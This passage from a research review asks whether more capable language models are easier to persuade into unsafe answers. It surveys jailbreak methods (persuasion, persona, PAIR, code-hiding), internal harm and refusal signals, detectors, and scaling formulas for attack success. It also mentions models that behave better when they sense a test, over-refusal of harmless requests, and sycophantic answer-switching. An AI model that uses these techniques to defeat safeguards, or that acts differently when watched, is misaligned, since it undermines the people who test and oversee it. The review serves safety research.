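This bias may not be limited to the largest models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. If more capable models notice tests more often and behave better when they do, tests will understate how easily those models can be persuaded into unsafe answers, and could hide inverse scaling in ordinary use.

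### What a fair test needs

A fair test would take several sizes of one model family, give each the same safety training, and pair every persuasive prompt with a matched control, as Meincke and colleagues did. HarmBench's tests of six model families came fairly close but had no such controls. The test should also make the same number of attempts on each model, use requests that are new to all of them, and run them without outside filters. The attack writer should have practised on all the models equally or on none of them.

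The judge should score a model's willingness to help separately from its skill. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that read images, judges some answers twice, once for whether the model recognised the hazard and once for whether it refused. *SABER* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, has a separate category for runs in which the model avoided harm only by abandoning the task or refusing needlessly, and 12.5% of runs fell into it. Researchers studying persuasion could record whether the model tried to help, then measure its skill on harmless tasks that use the same persuasive wording.

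Using several judges reduces the risk that one judge's blind spot decides the result. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same five judge models, each from a different company, for every target and counted a success only when at least four agreed. Researchers would still need to compare the panel's verdicts with human ones separately for each target, since all five judges could misread the same model's answers.

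Such a test also needs far more than 50 requests. With one attempt each and success rates near 50%, a study needs about 390 independent requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,560 for a 5-point difference. Comparing persuasion effects takes roughly twice as many requests, because each effect is a difference between two rates.

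## Why might better understanding make a model easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues briefly explained why GPT-4 was slightly easier to persuade, saying that models that understand persuasion better also respond to it more. This could happen in several ways. An attacker might use a model's training to be helpful to overcome its training to refuse. Safety training might not have covered requests that come with good arguments. A model might have learned from human writing to defer to experts and relatives, or it might treat an excuse as evidence that a request is harmless. Only some of these explanations imply that more capable models should be easier to persuade.

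### When helpfulness competes with refusal

Most of the training that turns a base model into an assistant rewards it for doing what the user asks, and safety training then adds exceptions. In 2023, researchers who attacked GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 called the conflict between the two "competing objectives". A jailbreak can exploit this conflict with a prompt that the model can't refuse without failing at something else it has learned to do, such as following an instruction about how to begin its reply.

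The usual formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback contains this conflict. The developer looks for a model π that maximises

average reward − β × (distance from π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The penalty stops the model from drifting too far and writing nonsense that happens to score well, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The distance is normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose there are only two possible replies, complying (*C*) and refusing (*R*), with rewards *r*(*C*) and *r*(*R*). The best model then satisfies

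ln[π(*C*)/π(*R*)] = ln[π₀(*C*)/π₀(*R*)] + [*r*(*C*) − *r*(*R*)]/β.

The left side is the log-odds of complying. Zero means an even chance, and positive numbers mean that the model is more likely to comply than refuse. On the right, the first term is the earlier model's inclination to comply, and the second is the push from safety training. Some invented numbers show how persuasion could change the result:

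| Invented request | Earlier inclination | Push from safety training | Log-odds of complying | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1 | −5 | −4 | 2% |
| Persuasive | +4 | −5 | −1 | 27% |
| Persuasive, in a style new to safety training | +4 | −2 | +2 | 88% |

In the second row, safety training is as strong as in the first, but the earlier model was much more likely to comply with the persuasive version. Real training only approximates the formula, and real models have more than two possible replies.

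A larger model might start out more inclined to comply because it can follow a long, well-argued prompt more closely, but its developer can also reward refusal more. If so, vulnerability should depend on how each developer balances compliance against refusal, which fits the large differences between model families in HarmBench.

This explanation also predicts that a persuaded model can still tell that the request is harmful. GPT-4o seemed able to do so in the test by Sachdeva and colleagues, where it refused the contrasting questions once the researchers told it to check the user's intent.

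### Requests that safety training never covered

The third row of the table shows the other failure that the 2023 researchers described, "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers nearly every kind of text that people write, while safety training uses a much narrower set of examples. A model may therefore be able to handle kinds of requests it was never trained to refuse. Attacks in code are the extreme case, and persuasion is a milder one. A model that learned to refuse a blunt request may not refuse the same request inside a page of professional reasoning.

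The researchers used the two failure modes to design new jailbreaks. These worked on every prompt in a collection of unsafe requests taken from the sets the developers had used to test the models, and they did better than earlier improvised attacks. This is good evidence that the two ideas help people find weaknesses, but weaker evidence that each attack works for the reason given, because a prompt designed to exploit one failure mode can succeed through another.

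They also argued that scaling alone won't solve the problem. A larger model trained in the same way still has conflicting objectives, and it can do more things that its safety training has not covered. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small filter in front of a large model would fail this standard if the large model could understand requests that the filter could not, as with Claude 3 Haiku and coded requests.

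On this account, more capable models are easier to persuade only while their safety training lags behind. Attacks should become less effective once developers have seen them, while new ones should keep working. The 2024 persuasion attack became less effective in the months after its publication, which fits this account.

This explanation works less well for plain persuasion, which small models can also understand. Larger models can follow longer and subtler arguments, so safety training has more to cover, but most prompts tested so far have been short.

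### Habits learned from human text

Meincke and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they think the most likely cause is their training text. In books and on social media, people defer to experts, return favours, stick to their commitments and treat members of their own group more leniently. A model that learns to predict such text also learns which response tends to follow which social cue. Human feedback may then reinforce these responses, because the people who rate answers prefer polite and cooperative ones.

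The best evidence for this is that some of the cues that worked give almost no reason to think a request is safe. Compliance nearly doubled in the unity prompts, where a relative asks the question instead of a stranger, but a regulated drug is no safer when a relative wants to make it. The commitment prompts, which worked best, contained no argument.

Another possible explanation for that last result is that, after answering one question about making a drug, the model continues the pattern of its own earlier reply, as in many-shot jailbreaking. The content of the first question seems to matter, since a harmless one had the opposite effect in Jordan's milder tests.

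If this account is right, a better predictor of human text might copy human weaknesses more faithfully, just as larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often on TruthfulQA. But people also check credentials, turn down pushy relatives and write about how they spotted a con artist. A model that predicts people more accurately should learn these responses too. In the drug study, the models sometimes identified the tactic in their written reasoning. One wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". So the account predicts that persuasion will affect models roughly as it affects people, but not that the effect will grow with capability.

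The study also cannot separate the two proposed sources of the habit, pretraining and human feedback, because Meincke and colleagues tested only finished commercial models. If the habit comes from pretraining, a base model should already continue conversations this way. If it comes mostly from human feedback, it should appear or grow during post-training, and a small model trained on a lot of feedback could be easier to persuade than a large model trained on little.

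### How much should an excuse count?

Better understanding could make a model easier to persuade most directly by making it more sensitive to context. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question, and a good assistant should notice anything that helps tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by supplying false context.

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, describe this with an idea from psychology called framing theory. People judge a treatment differently if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, although the facts are the same. In their model, a request has a fixed goal, with a list of benefits *r* and a list of penalties *b*. The framing *F* supplies a weight *ω*(*F*) for each item, and the model complies if

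*ω*(*F*) · (*r* − *b*) > *U*,

where *U* is a threshold learned in training. Changing the framing can turn a refusal into compliance without changing the goal, because it makes some considerations count for more and others for less. Farzam and colleagues assume this rule, and use it to motivate a detector that looks for suspicious framing. The rule doesn't say whether framing affects a more capable model more strongly.

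In a simpler example, suppose the log-odds are for the request being harmful, and the model refuses if they are above zero. The topic alone gives +2, which is an 88% chance of harm, and a professional excuse contributes −3 at full weight. A model that gives the excuse a weight of only 0.2 reaches 2 − 0.6 = +1.4 and refuses. A model that gives it full weight reaches 2 − 3 = −1 and complies. The model switches from refusing to complying when the weight passes two-thirds, so if greater capability means giving context more weight, more capable models are easier to persuade.

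But the excuse deserves −3 only if it is much more common among honest users than among malicious ones. The value of any piece of evidence, in log-odds, is

ln[P(excuse | harmful) / P(excuse | harmless)].

If 20% of harmless users mention their profession and 1% of malicious users do, a mention changes the log-odds that the user is malicious by ln(0.01/0.20), or about −3. But anyone can type the same sentence, and attackers will copy an excuse that works. If the share of malicious users who mention a profession rises to 10%, the change shrinks to ln(0.10/0.20), or about −0.7, and at 20% it is zero.

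| Invented model | Change due to the excuse | Log-odds of harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes little use of context | −0.6 | +1.4 | Refuses |
| Takes the excuse at face value | −3.0 | −1.0 | Complies |
| Allows for liars (10% use the excuse) | −0.7 | +1.3 | Refuses |

The first and third models reach almost the same score for different reasons. The first barely uses the excuse, while the third understands both the excuse and how easy it is to fake. As models improve, they could therefore become easier to persuade and then harder again. Better understanding alone doesn't determine whether a model becomes easier or harder to persuade, because a model can understand an excuse without understanding how little it proves.

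Whether a model should refuse also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A threshold of zero treats them as equally bad. If helping a malicious user does ten times as much harm as helping an honest one does good, the model should refuse whenever the log-odds of harm are above ln(1/10), or about −2.3. Even the model that takes the excuse at face value would then refuse, because its log-odds are −1. Two models could therefore understand context equally well but differ in how easily people persuade them, because their developers set different thresholds.

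### Crude refusal and harmless users

The first model in the example resists persuasion partly by ignoring people who are telling the truth. Suppose few attackers use the excuse yet, so it really is worth −3. Of every 100 people who offer it, about 27 are malicious and 73 are harmless, and this model refuses them all. Once 10% of malicious users have copied the excuse, about 79 are malicious and 21 are harmless, so refusing everyone makes much more sense. But the model still refuses some honest people, and better understanding doesn't help them if nothing they can type distinguishes them from a liar.

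Some context carries information that an attacker can't fake, because it changes what the answer would contain. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 15 open models on ordinary requests with one or two violent-sounding words added. In one request, the user asked for synonyms of "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered, while Gemma 3 12B refused because of the word "murder". This is an over-refusal. A model that understands the sentence better can be more helpful here without being less safe, because a list of synonyms is harmless whoever asks for it.

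Across the whole test set of reworded requests, the typical model refused 32.1% of the harmful ones and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Models refused 64.8% of harmful requests reworded with slang, misspellings or technical terms, but only 4.7% of those reworded to include a persuasive argument.

Persuasion probably didn't produce a harmful answer every time Mishra and colleagues recorded no refusal. They detected refusals by searching for set phrases. An outside audit examined 135 answers to harmful requests that this method had not counted as refusals and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitized answers, or refusals worded differently.

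Mishra and colleagues also show how hard it is to resist attacks without turning away harmless users. They trained small classifiers to detect harm from a model's internal activity. One did very well when they set its threshold using harmless requests with violent-sounding words. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models themselves refused only 4% of such requests. The classifier had mostly replaced false alarms about violent words with false alarms about strange framing.

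A model's resistance to persuasion means little unless we also know how often it refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is impossible to persuade. If a stronger model complies with persuasive prompts more often than a weaker one but refuses far fewer harmless requests, its developer may simply have accepted more unsafe answers in exchange for fewer unnecessary refusals.

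### Does persuasion hide the harm or only weaken the refusal?

The explanations predict different things about what happens inside a persuaded model. If helpfulness is competing with refusal, the model should still represent the request as harmful. If safety training never covered the wording, or if the model treats the excuse as evidence, it should represent the request as less harmful.

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is a "direction", a pattern that is stronger when a prompt resembles the harmful group. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction that controls whether a model refuses. The paper tested a small Qwen model on 128 harmful instructions, adding either a gibberish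 attack suffix or, for comparison, random suffixes of the same length. The attack suffix weakened the direction to nearly the level seen with harmless instructions. This result doesn't show whether the attack kept the model from recognizing the harm or only kept it from refusing.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to distinguish whether a model recognizes a request as harmful from whether it refuses. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, after the fixed formatting that follows every request. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, the activations at the first point still resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the second point they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered. The first point seems to reflect harm and the second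 the decision to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same.

Zhao and colleagues tested the harm and refusal directions by asking models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request such as making a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful request, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction seems to make models use the language of refusal, whatever they would otherwise conclude about harm.

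Zhao and colleagues then turned the harm direction into a detector, Latent Guard, and tested it on persuasive prompts that had succeeded. On Qwen2 it caught 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. They conclude that some jailbreaks reduce refusal without reversing the model's internal judgment of harm. For persuasion on Qwen2, this favours the competing-objectives explanation.

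Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar results in Qwen2.5 7B. Giving the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewriting the request with PAIR made it look harmless to the model, although the refusal signal was still active. Hiding the request in computer code suppressed both signals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) likewise found that, in role-play attacks, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer began.

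In the persona and PAIR attacks, the signals for harm and refusal both came back strongly while the model was writing its harmful answer, too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues therefore trained models to refuse when a harm signal appeared at either stage. The average success rate across four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its original level on both models, and over-refusal fell slightly too. This suggests that the models had information about harm that they weren't using, and that developers can sometimes reduce harmful answers and over-refusal at the same time.

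*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) had earlier found that effective jailbreaks did lower the harm signal in most of the models it tested, though the size of the drop had no clear relationship with success. It covered 25 types of jailbreak on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but not the persuasion techniques from the list of 40. One reason its result differs may be that it took its main measurement at the end of the instruction format, where later work mostly finds the refusal decision. The researchers were aware of this problem and also tried averaging over the whole prompt.

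Ball and colleagues also found that the two failure modes from 2023, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, may be less separate inside a model than their descriptions suggest. They took the change in activations that one type of jailbreak causes and subtracted it while the model was processing another type. This usually stopped the second attack, even when the two attacks exploited different failure modes. When they subtracted a random pattern instead, more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

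Mishra and colleagues ran the most direct test of persuasion, which included 750 persuasive versions of harmful requests. They confirmed that activations at the end of the request mostly reflect something that models share, while those just before the reply reflect each model's own decision. But persuasion weakened the harm signal at the end of the request in all 15 models. They measured the signal as the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Persuasion lowered this probability by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model and how they calculated the score.

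Mishra and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion about Latent Guard, which did worse than Llama Guard 3 on persuasive prompts in every model. The tests differ. A detector can catch 75% of successful attacks partly by flagging a lot of prompts, so its catch rate means little without its false alarm rate on harmless prompts in a similar style. When Mishra and colleagues wrapped harmful and harmless requests in the same kinds of jailbreaks, Latent Guard did little better than chance at telling them apart.

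Persuasion seems to change how harmful a request looks inside a model, as well as whether the model refuses. But the drop disappeared when a classifier trained on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples used activations from the same point in the prompt. This classifier also outperformed one that used a general-purpose summary of the text, on persuasive prompts in all 15 models. The activations therefore still contained the information needed to recognise these requests as harmful, though the models may not have used it to decide whether to refuse.

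The content of the persuasive argument probably contributes to the weaker signal, as it would if models were treating excuses as evidence. If unfamiliar wording were the whole problem, slang and misspellings should have caused similar trouble. But with the simple harm score, more training examples cut the drop from slang and misspellings from 0.08 to 0.02, while the drop from persuasion remained.

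None of this shows that better understanding makes the signal easier to weaken. The drop was largest in Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 8B. The Gemma 3 models tested ranged from 4 to 27 billion parameters, so the drop seems to depend more on model family than on size.

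## Across many models, does capability go with more or less resistance?

Most of the comparisons so far involved two or three models at a time, so one developer's approach to safety training could decide the result. Testing many models should average out some of the differences between developers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested 29 models against conversational attacks and found that more capable models were harder to jailbreak. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) had reported weak correlations in the opposite direction. The 2025 paper cites *Safetywashing* as agreeing with its finding, which seems to be a misreading.

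### More than 600 pairings

The attackers were 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Safety-trained models usually refuse to write attacks, so the researchers removed that training, then checked that this had changed each model's general test score by no more than 4 percentage points. The targets were the same 22 models with their safety training intact, plus seven closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which made more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

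They used four attacks. PAIR revises its prompt after each failure, TAP tries several revisions at once and develops the most promising ones, and Crescendo leads up to the request over several turns. The fourth was a simplified version of the persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) from the 2024 study. For each request, the attacker tried 25 of the 40 persuasion techniques, chosen at random. It had no special training and did not learn from its failures.

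The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of 50 HarmBench requests that got at least one harmful answer within 25 attempts. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues kept the result of the most successful attack. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of 14 subjects from mathematics to law, on which guessing scores about 0.11.

More capable models were better attackers and harder targets. The correlation between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its average success was more than 0.84. The highest ASR any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose towards 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly after that. A curve of this shape explained 83% of the variation between targets when the researchers left out four unusually robust Llama models. They found the same patterns when they ran PAIR on 50 requests from another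 test set.

This evidence is much more about conversational attacks in general than about persuasion. The persuasion attack was the weakest of the four overall, so it rarely determined a pair's result, and the researchers didn't run it on the closed models. It did relatively well against the better-protected open models. The other attacks also involved some persuasion, since PAIR can use emotional appeals, but they mixed it with role-play and rewording.

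The simplified persuasion attack was probably much weaker than the original. The original used a trained writer and up to 120 attempts, and it worked on 68% of requests to Llama-2 7B, one of the hardest models to break here.

The fall in ASR above 0.62 depends almost entirely on the closed models, because the best open target scored 0.63. The closed models came from companies that invest heavily in safety training, which could explain their resistance as well as capability does. Their MMLU-Pro scores also came from published results, whereas the researchers tested the open models themselves and did not let them reason in writing before answering. Part of the gap in scores could come from this difference in how the models were tested.

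One result favours capability as the explanation for the low success rates. Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to the open Qwen2.5 models alone, and it predicted the success rates for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI quite well. If those companies' safety training were the main reason for the low rates, the closed models should have resisted better than the curve predicted.

The set-up may also have helped the more capable targets resist. Every target received a safety instruction that Meta wrote for Llama 2, and a more capable model may follow such an instruction better. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 58% between capability and scores on a test of following simple instructions.

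### What makes a strong attacker

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasiveness, as human con artists do. They add that the correlations don't establish a cause and that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure persuasive skill directly.

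Another possible reason is that the science scores were less reliable, which would weaken their correlation with skill at attacking. Many questions in chemistry or physics need several steps of working, which the models couldn't write down. Qwen2.5 32B scored 18 points higher in chemistry after the researchers removed its safety training, although that procedure taught it no chemistry. Its scores in psychology, philosophy, health and economics each moved by 3 points at most.

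Even if the explanation is right, it concerns the persuading model. A target that knows more psychology might be easier to persuade with a good argument, or quicker to notice a manipulative one. The study didn't compare targets' success rates by subject.

### From a capability gap to a success rate

Panfilov and colleagues turned their results into a formula that predicts the ASR from the capability gap, the difference in ability between attacker and target. They express scores and success rates as log-odds, also called logits:

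logit(*p*) = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

On this scale, a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts more than four times as much as a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The capability gap is

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

and for a typical target they give

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The first number measures how much a bigger gap in scores helps the attacker. The second, −0.79, converts to an ASR of about 31% when attacker and target have equal scores.

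To forecast how well people will do against future models, the researchers represent a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which has a logit of 2.18. A target with a score of 0.80 has a logit of 1.39, so the gap is 0.79 in the attacker's favour. The formula gives odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a predicted ASR of 64%. Against a target with a score of 0.95, the gap is −0.77 and the predicted ASR falls to 11%.

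But the −0.79 doesn't match the study's own results. An appendix lists a curve for each of 23 targets other than the four unusual Llama models, and only one has a second number that low. The median is +1.23, which means an ASR of 77% at equal scores. Those curves seem to use the better of two attacks, but using the best of four could only have raised the success rates. The researchers also write that an attacker is highly effective while its capability "exceeds or matches the target's", which fits 77% much better than 31%.

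The next table shows how much this matters. The last column uses the medians of the separate curves, which are 1.45 for the first number and +1.23 for the second.

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap for an attacker at 0.898 | ASR, published formula | ASR, medians of separate curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | +0.79 | 64% | 91% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% | 53% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% | 9% |

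Both versions predict that the attacker succeeds less often as the target improves. But under the published formula, a human attacker rarely succeeds once a model is somewhat better than a person at the test. With the other numbers, the attacker still succeeds on more than half of the requests at that point.

### One attacker, two sizes of target

Each separate curve comes from testing many attackers on one target, so it shows directly that stronger attackers do better. Comparing the curves across targets shows whether stronger targets resist better. The table below uses the curves to estimate the ASR for two models from each of five families, with the smaller model first. Each model faces the same two attackers, a middling one with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.40 and one as strong as the best in the study, at 0.62.

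| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | ASR, attacker at 0.40 | ASR, attacker at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 70 | 4%, 7% | 12%, 14% |
| Llama 3 | 8, 70 | 14%, 29% | 34%, 58% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 | 38%, 56% | 69%, 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7, 72 | 91%, 71% | 99%, 94% |
| Vicuna | 7, 13 | 80%, 66% | 93%, 89% |

The larger model resisted better in the Qwen2.5 and Vicuna families, but worse in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The Llama 2 models were too close to rank. These estimates come from fitted curves and 50 requests, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gaps of around 15 to 25 points are harder to dismiss.

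The study's overall trend therefore doesn't hold reliably within a model family. This agrees with HarmBench, which found that size and robustness were unrelated within families. The Llama 3 result also agrees with SORRY-Bench, in which persuasion worked more often on the 70B version than on the 8B version.

Three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B are the exceptions to the overall trend. According to their curves, an equally capable attacker would succeed on only 2% to 5% of requests to the Llama 2 models and 14% of requests to Llama 3 8B. Panfilov and colleagues think that Llama 2 was robust partly because it refused too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Meta probably used adversarial training on Llama 3 8B. Later, more capable Llama models follow the general trend again.

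These exceptions show that a developer can make a weak model very hard to break, at least with these attacks, but that the extra resistance doesn't automatically carry over to the developer's next model. Leaving out these four models makes the relationship between capability and resistance look more consistent than it is, because safety training mattered more than capability for them.

### Will human attackers lose their effect?

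Panfilov and colleagues use their formula to forecast that people will become less effective at breaking models as those models surpass human ability. No people took part in the study. The researchers treat a human attacker as a language model that scores 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, and assume that this attacker uses methods like the four they tested.

People are likely to break both assumptions. The researchers point out that people keep learning and can reuse a trick that worked on one request on many others. They also found that better attack methods move the whole curve, so an attacker can succeed across a wider capability gap. A person with a mediocre test score may be an excellent liar, and if test scores don't predict persuasive skill, the formula could be badly wrong for the attackers who matter most.

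Real attackers can also use other models. The study found that more capable open models make better attackers, and it warned that each new release puts existing systems at greater risk. So even if people can no longer break a target unaided, they may still succeed with a strong open model. Safety then depends on the gap in capability between the target and the best attacking model people can get.

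The curves fit worst for the targets that most resemble future models. The separate curves for o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro explained only 29% to 47% of the variation in attack success rate. They were also flatter than most, which suggests that an attacker's success against such models falls more slowly as the capability gap widens.

The forecast also depends on how the capability gap is measured, and the data don't settle which measure is best. Panfilov and colleagues compared four measures. The ratio of the two scores, on a log scale, fitted slightly better than the difference in log-odds. They chose log-odds because they expected it to work better near the top of the scale, where they had few models.

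The ratio gives a very different forecast, in which human attackers would lose only a little of their effect however capable models became. A target with a perfect score would be only 11% ahead of a human attacker who scores 0.898, which is about the lead that Qwen2.5 72B has over Qwen2.5 32B.

In the prompt injection contest described earlier, people succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 only about once in 200 attempts, so attacking a strong model can already be slow, but it sometimes works.

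### Which way does *Safetywashing* point?

Ren and colleagues studied safety benchmarks rather than attacks themselves. They worried that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as gains in safety, a practice they call "safetywashing". To find which benchmarks are open to this, they measured how closely scores on each one correlate with general capability.

The study tested 26 open chat models on 12 standard benchmarks and combined each model's results into one capability score. It weighted the benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores on which the models differ most. This score captured about 71% of the variation. The study then calculated the rank correlation of each safety benchmark with capability and with the amount of computation used in training.

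| Attack | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG (gibberish suffixes) | −28.4% | −9.2% |

These negative numbers mean that more capable models resisted better if the benchmark score counts successful attacks, but worse if it counts failed attacks.

Ren and colleagues converted every safety measure so that a higher score means a safer model. For example, they replaced the share of successful attacks with the share of failed ones. They state that a negative correlation means safety gets worse as capability rises. The correlation for jailbreak resistance was negative, so more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak.

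Two other results in the paper follow the same rule. The correlation for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, was −66.8%, and Ren and colleagues say it gets worse as models become more capable. The correlations for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks were between −81% and −88%, because more knowledge gives a lower safety score on that benchmark.

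Panfilov and colleagues nevertheless cite *Safetywashing* as finding a negative correlation between capability and jailbreaking *success*, and describe their own results as consistent with it. They seem to have overlooked the conversion. More capable models are still more resistant in their data, but *Safetywashing* doesn't support that finding.

The evidence doesn't strongly contradict it either. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 39% in either direction before it is unlikely to be due to chance, and only the correlation for TAP does. Even that threshold is lenient, since it treats the eight Qwen models as unrelated. Ren and colleagues also call the correlations for jailbreaks low. The human-written jailbreaks were 1,405 templates that people had shared, similar to a well-known role-play prompt, so they are weak evidence about persuasion.

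The two studies probably disagree because they tested different models. The most capable model in the 2024 sample was Mixtral 8x22B. Panfilov and colleagues describe its smaller relative, Mixtral 8x7B, as having minimal safety training. The very robust Llama 2 models had middling capability scores, and the sample included no closed models. In the 2025 sample, the most capable models were closed models from companies with large safety teams. Each correlation may partly reflect how much effort the developers of the most capable models in that sample had put into safety.

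The attacks differed too. Ren and colleagues used prompts that HarmBench had prepared in advance, while Panfilov and colleagues let the attacker adapt to most targets. With fixed prompts, the weakest models may have looked safe because they couldn't give a useful answer. Ren and colleagues' 2024 sample included a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, whose capability score was far below the rest.

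Ren and colleagues also ran a test closer to persuasion, RuLES, which gives a model a rule in a short scenario and checks whether the model follows it. In the basic version, the correlation between capability and rule-following was 42%. When the user tried to reinterpret the rule misleadingly or disguised a request to break it, the correlation fell to 16%, which chance could easily produce with so few models. More capable models tended to follow rules better, but that advantage mostly disappeared when the user tried to get them to break the rule.

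### Newer comparisons

Niloy and Rahaman found a correlation of −0.64 between parameter count and ASR in their seven open models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to resist better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). They conclude that size doesn't significantly predict robustness. However, with only seven models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.8 in either direction to be significant. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.94 to +0.22, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

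The attack closest to persuasion in the test was hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or education. It succeeded 82% of the time on the 3B Llama 3.2 and 32% on the 14B Phi-4, and its success rates put the seven models in the same order as the overall ASR. By contrast, attacks that disguised requests with codes, odd spelling or other languages worked between 56% and 72% of the time on every model, with no clear link to size.

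But size can't explain the largest difference in the study. Mistral 7B had an overall ASR of 62%, compared with 29% for Qwen2.5 7B, which is the same size. Mistral also had little resistance to begin with, giving at least partly harmful answers to 46% of the plain requests, while no other model exceeded 4%.

Some studies find that mid-range models are the most vulnerable. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested 46 models from 13 families. Its attack starts with a written prompt, which may use persuasion or other tactics. An optimiser with access to a model's internals then adjusts the prompt's numerical representation, and the result is turned back into text. The attack success rate was highest for the 14B Qwen2.5, 9B Qwen3.5 and 12B Gemma models, and lower for both smaller and larger models in each family.

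This looks like the rise and fall expected if models first become able to carry out a request and later become better at refusing it. Wu and colleagues mention a similar idea, that capacity affects how well a model parses an attack and infers its intent. They didn't test it, and they warn against reading the peaks as evidence of a particular threshold. Other families in the study had no peak. ASR rose with size in Vicuna, from 54% at 7B to 63% at 33B, and fell in Yi, from 65% at 6B to 47% at 34B.

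The figures also need checking. The researchers ran two versions of their search on each open model, and for at least 17 models the second version's ASR is exactly 14.4 points below the first's. Separate measurements would almost never differ by the same amount so often. Until someone repeats the tests, the peaks are weak evidence for any pattern.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompts developed on Qwen2.5 14B against closed models. Averaged over the two versions, the prompts succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 21% on Sonnet 4.5 and 17.5% on Opus 4.5, so the larger Claude models resisted better. But among Google's models, the prompts succeeded more often on the newer one, with 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.5% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

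A newer model can also be less robust than an older one from another company. In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared GPT and DeepSeek models on HarmBench using seven types of attack. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo resisted more consistently than the DeepSeek models, although DeepSeek-R1 came out more than a year later. DeepSeek partly resisted some automated attacks, including a version of TAP, but was more vulnerable to handwritten ones. The researchers attribute GPT-4 Turbo's advantage to more safety training, but they couldn't test this explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

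## Are more capable models easier to argue out of a correct answer?

A model's refusals depend partly on what its developer trained it to refuse, and developers rarely publish the details. Factual questions avoid much of this problem because they have right answers that no developer trains a model to withhold. If better understanding makes a model easier to persuade, more capable models should also be easier to argue out of correct answers.

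In the usual test, a model answers a question, a persuader (normally another model) argues for a wrong answer over several turns, and researchers count how often the first model switches. Models sometimes switch without any argument. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), a study of the habit of agreeing with the user, gave a partly trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model conversations in which the assistant had already given a verdict. When the user said only that they had been looking at the question again, the model's probability of dropping the verdict averaged 0.46.

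A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on such a test, but no user could correct it. Tests should therefore also measure how often a model accepts a valid correction after getting a question wrong.

### Nine models on knowledge and safety questions

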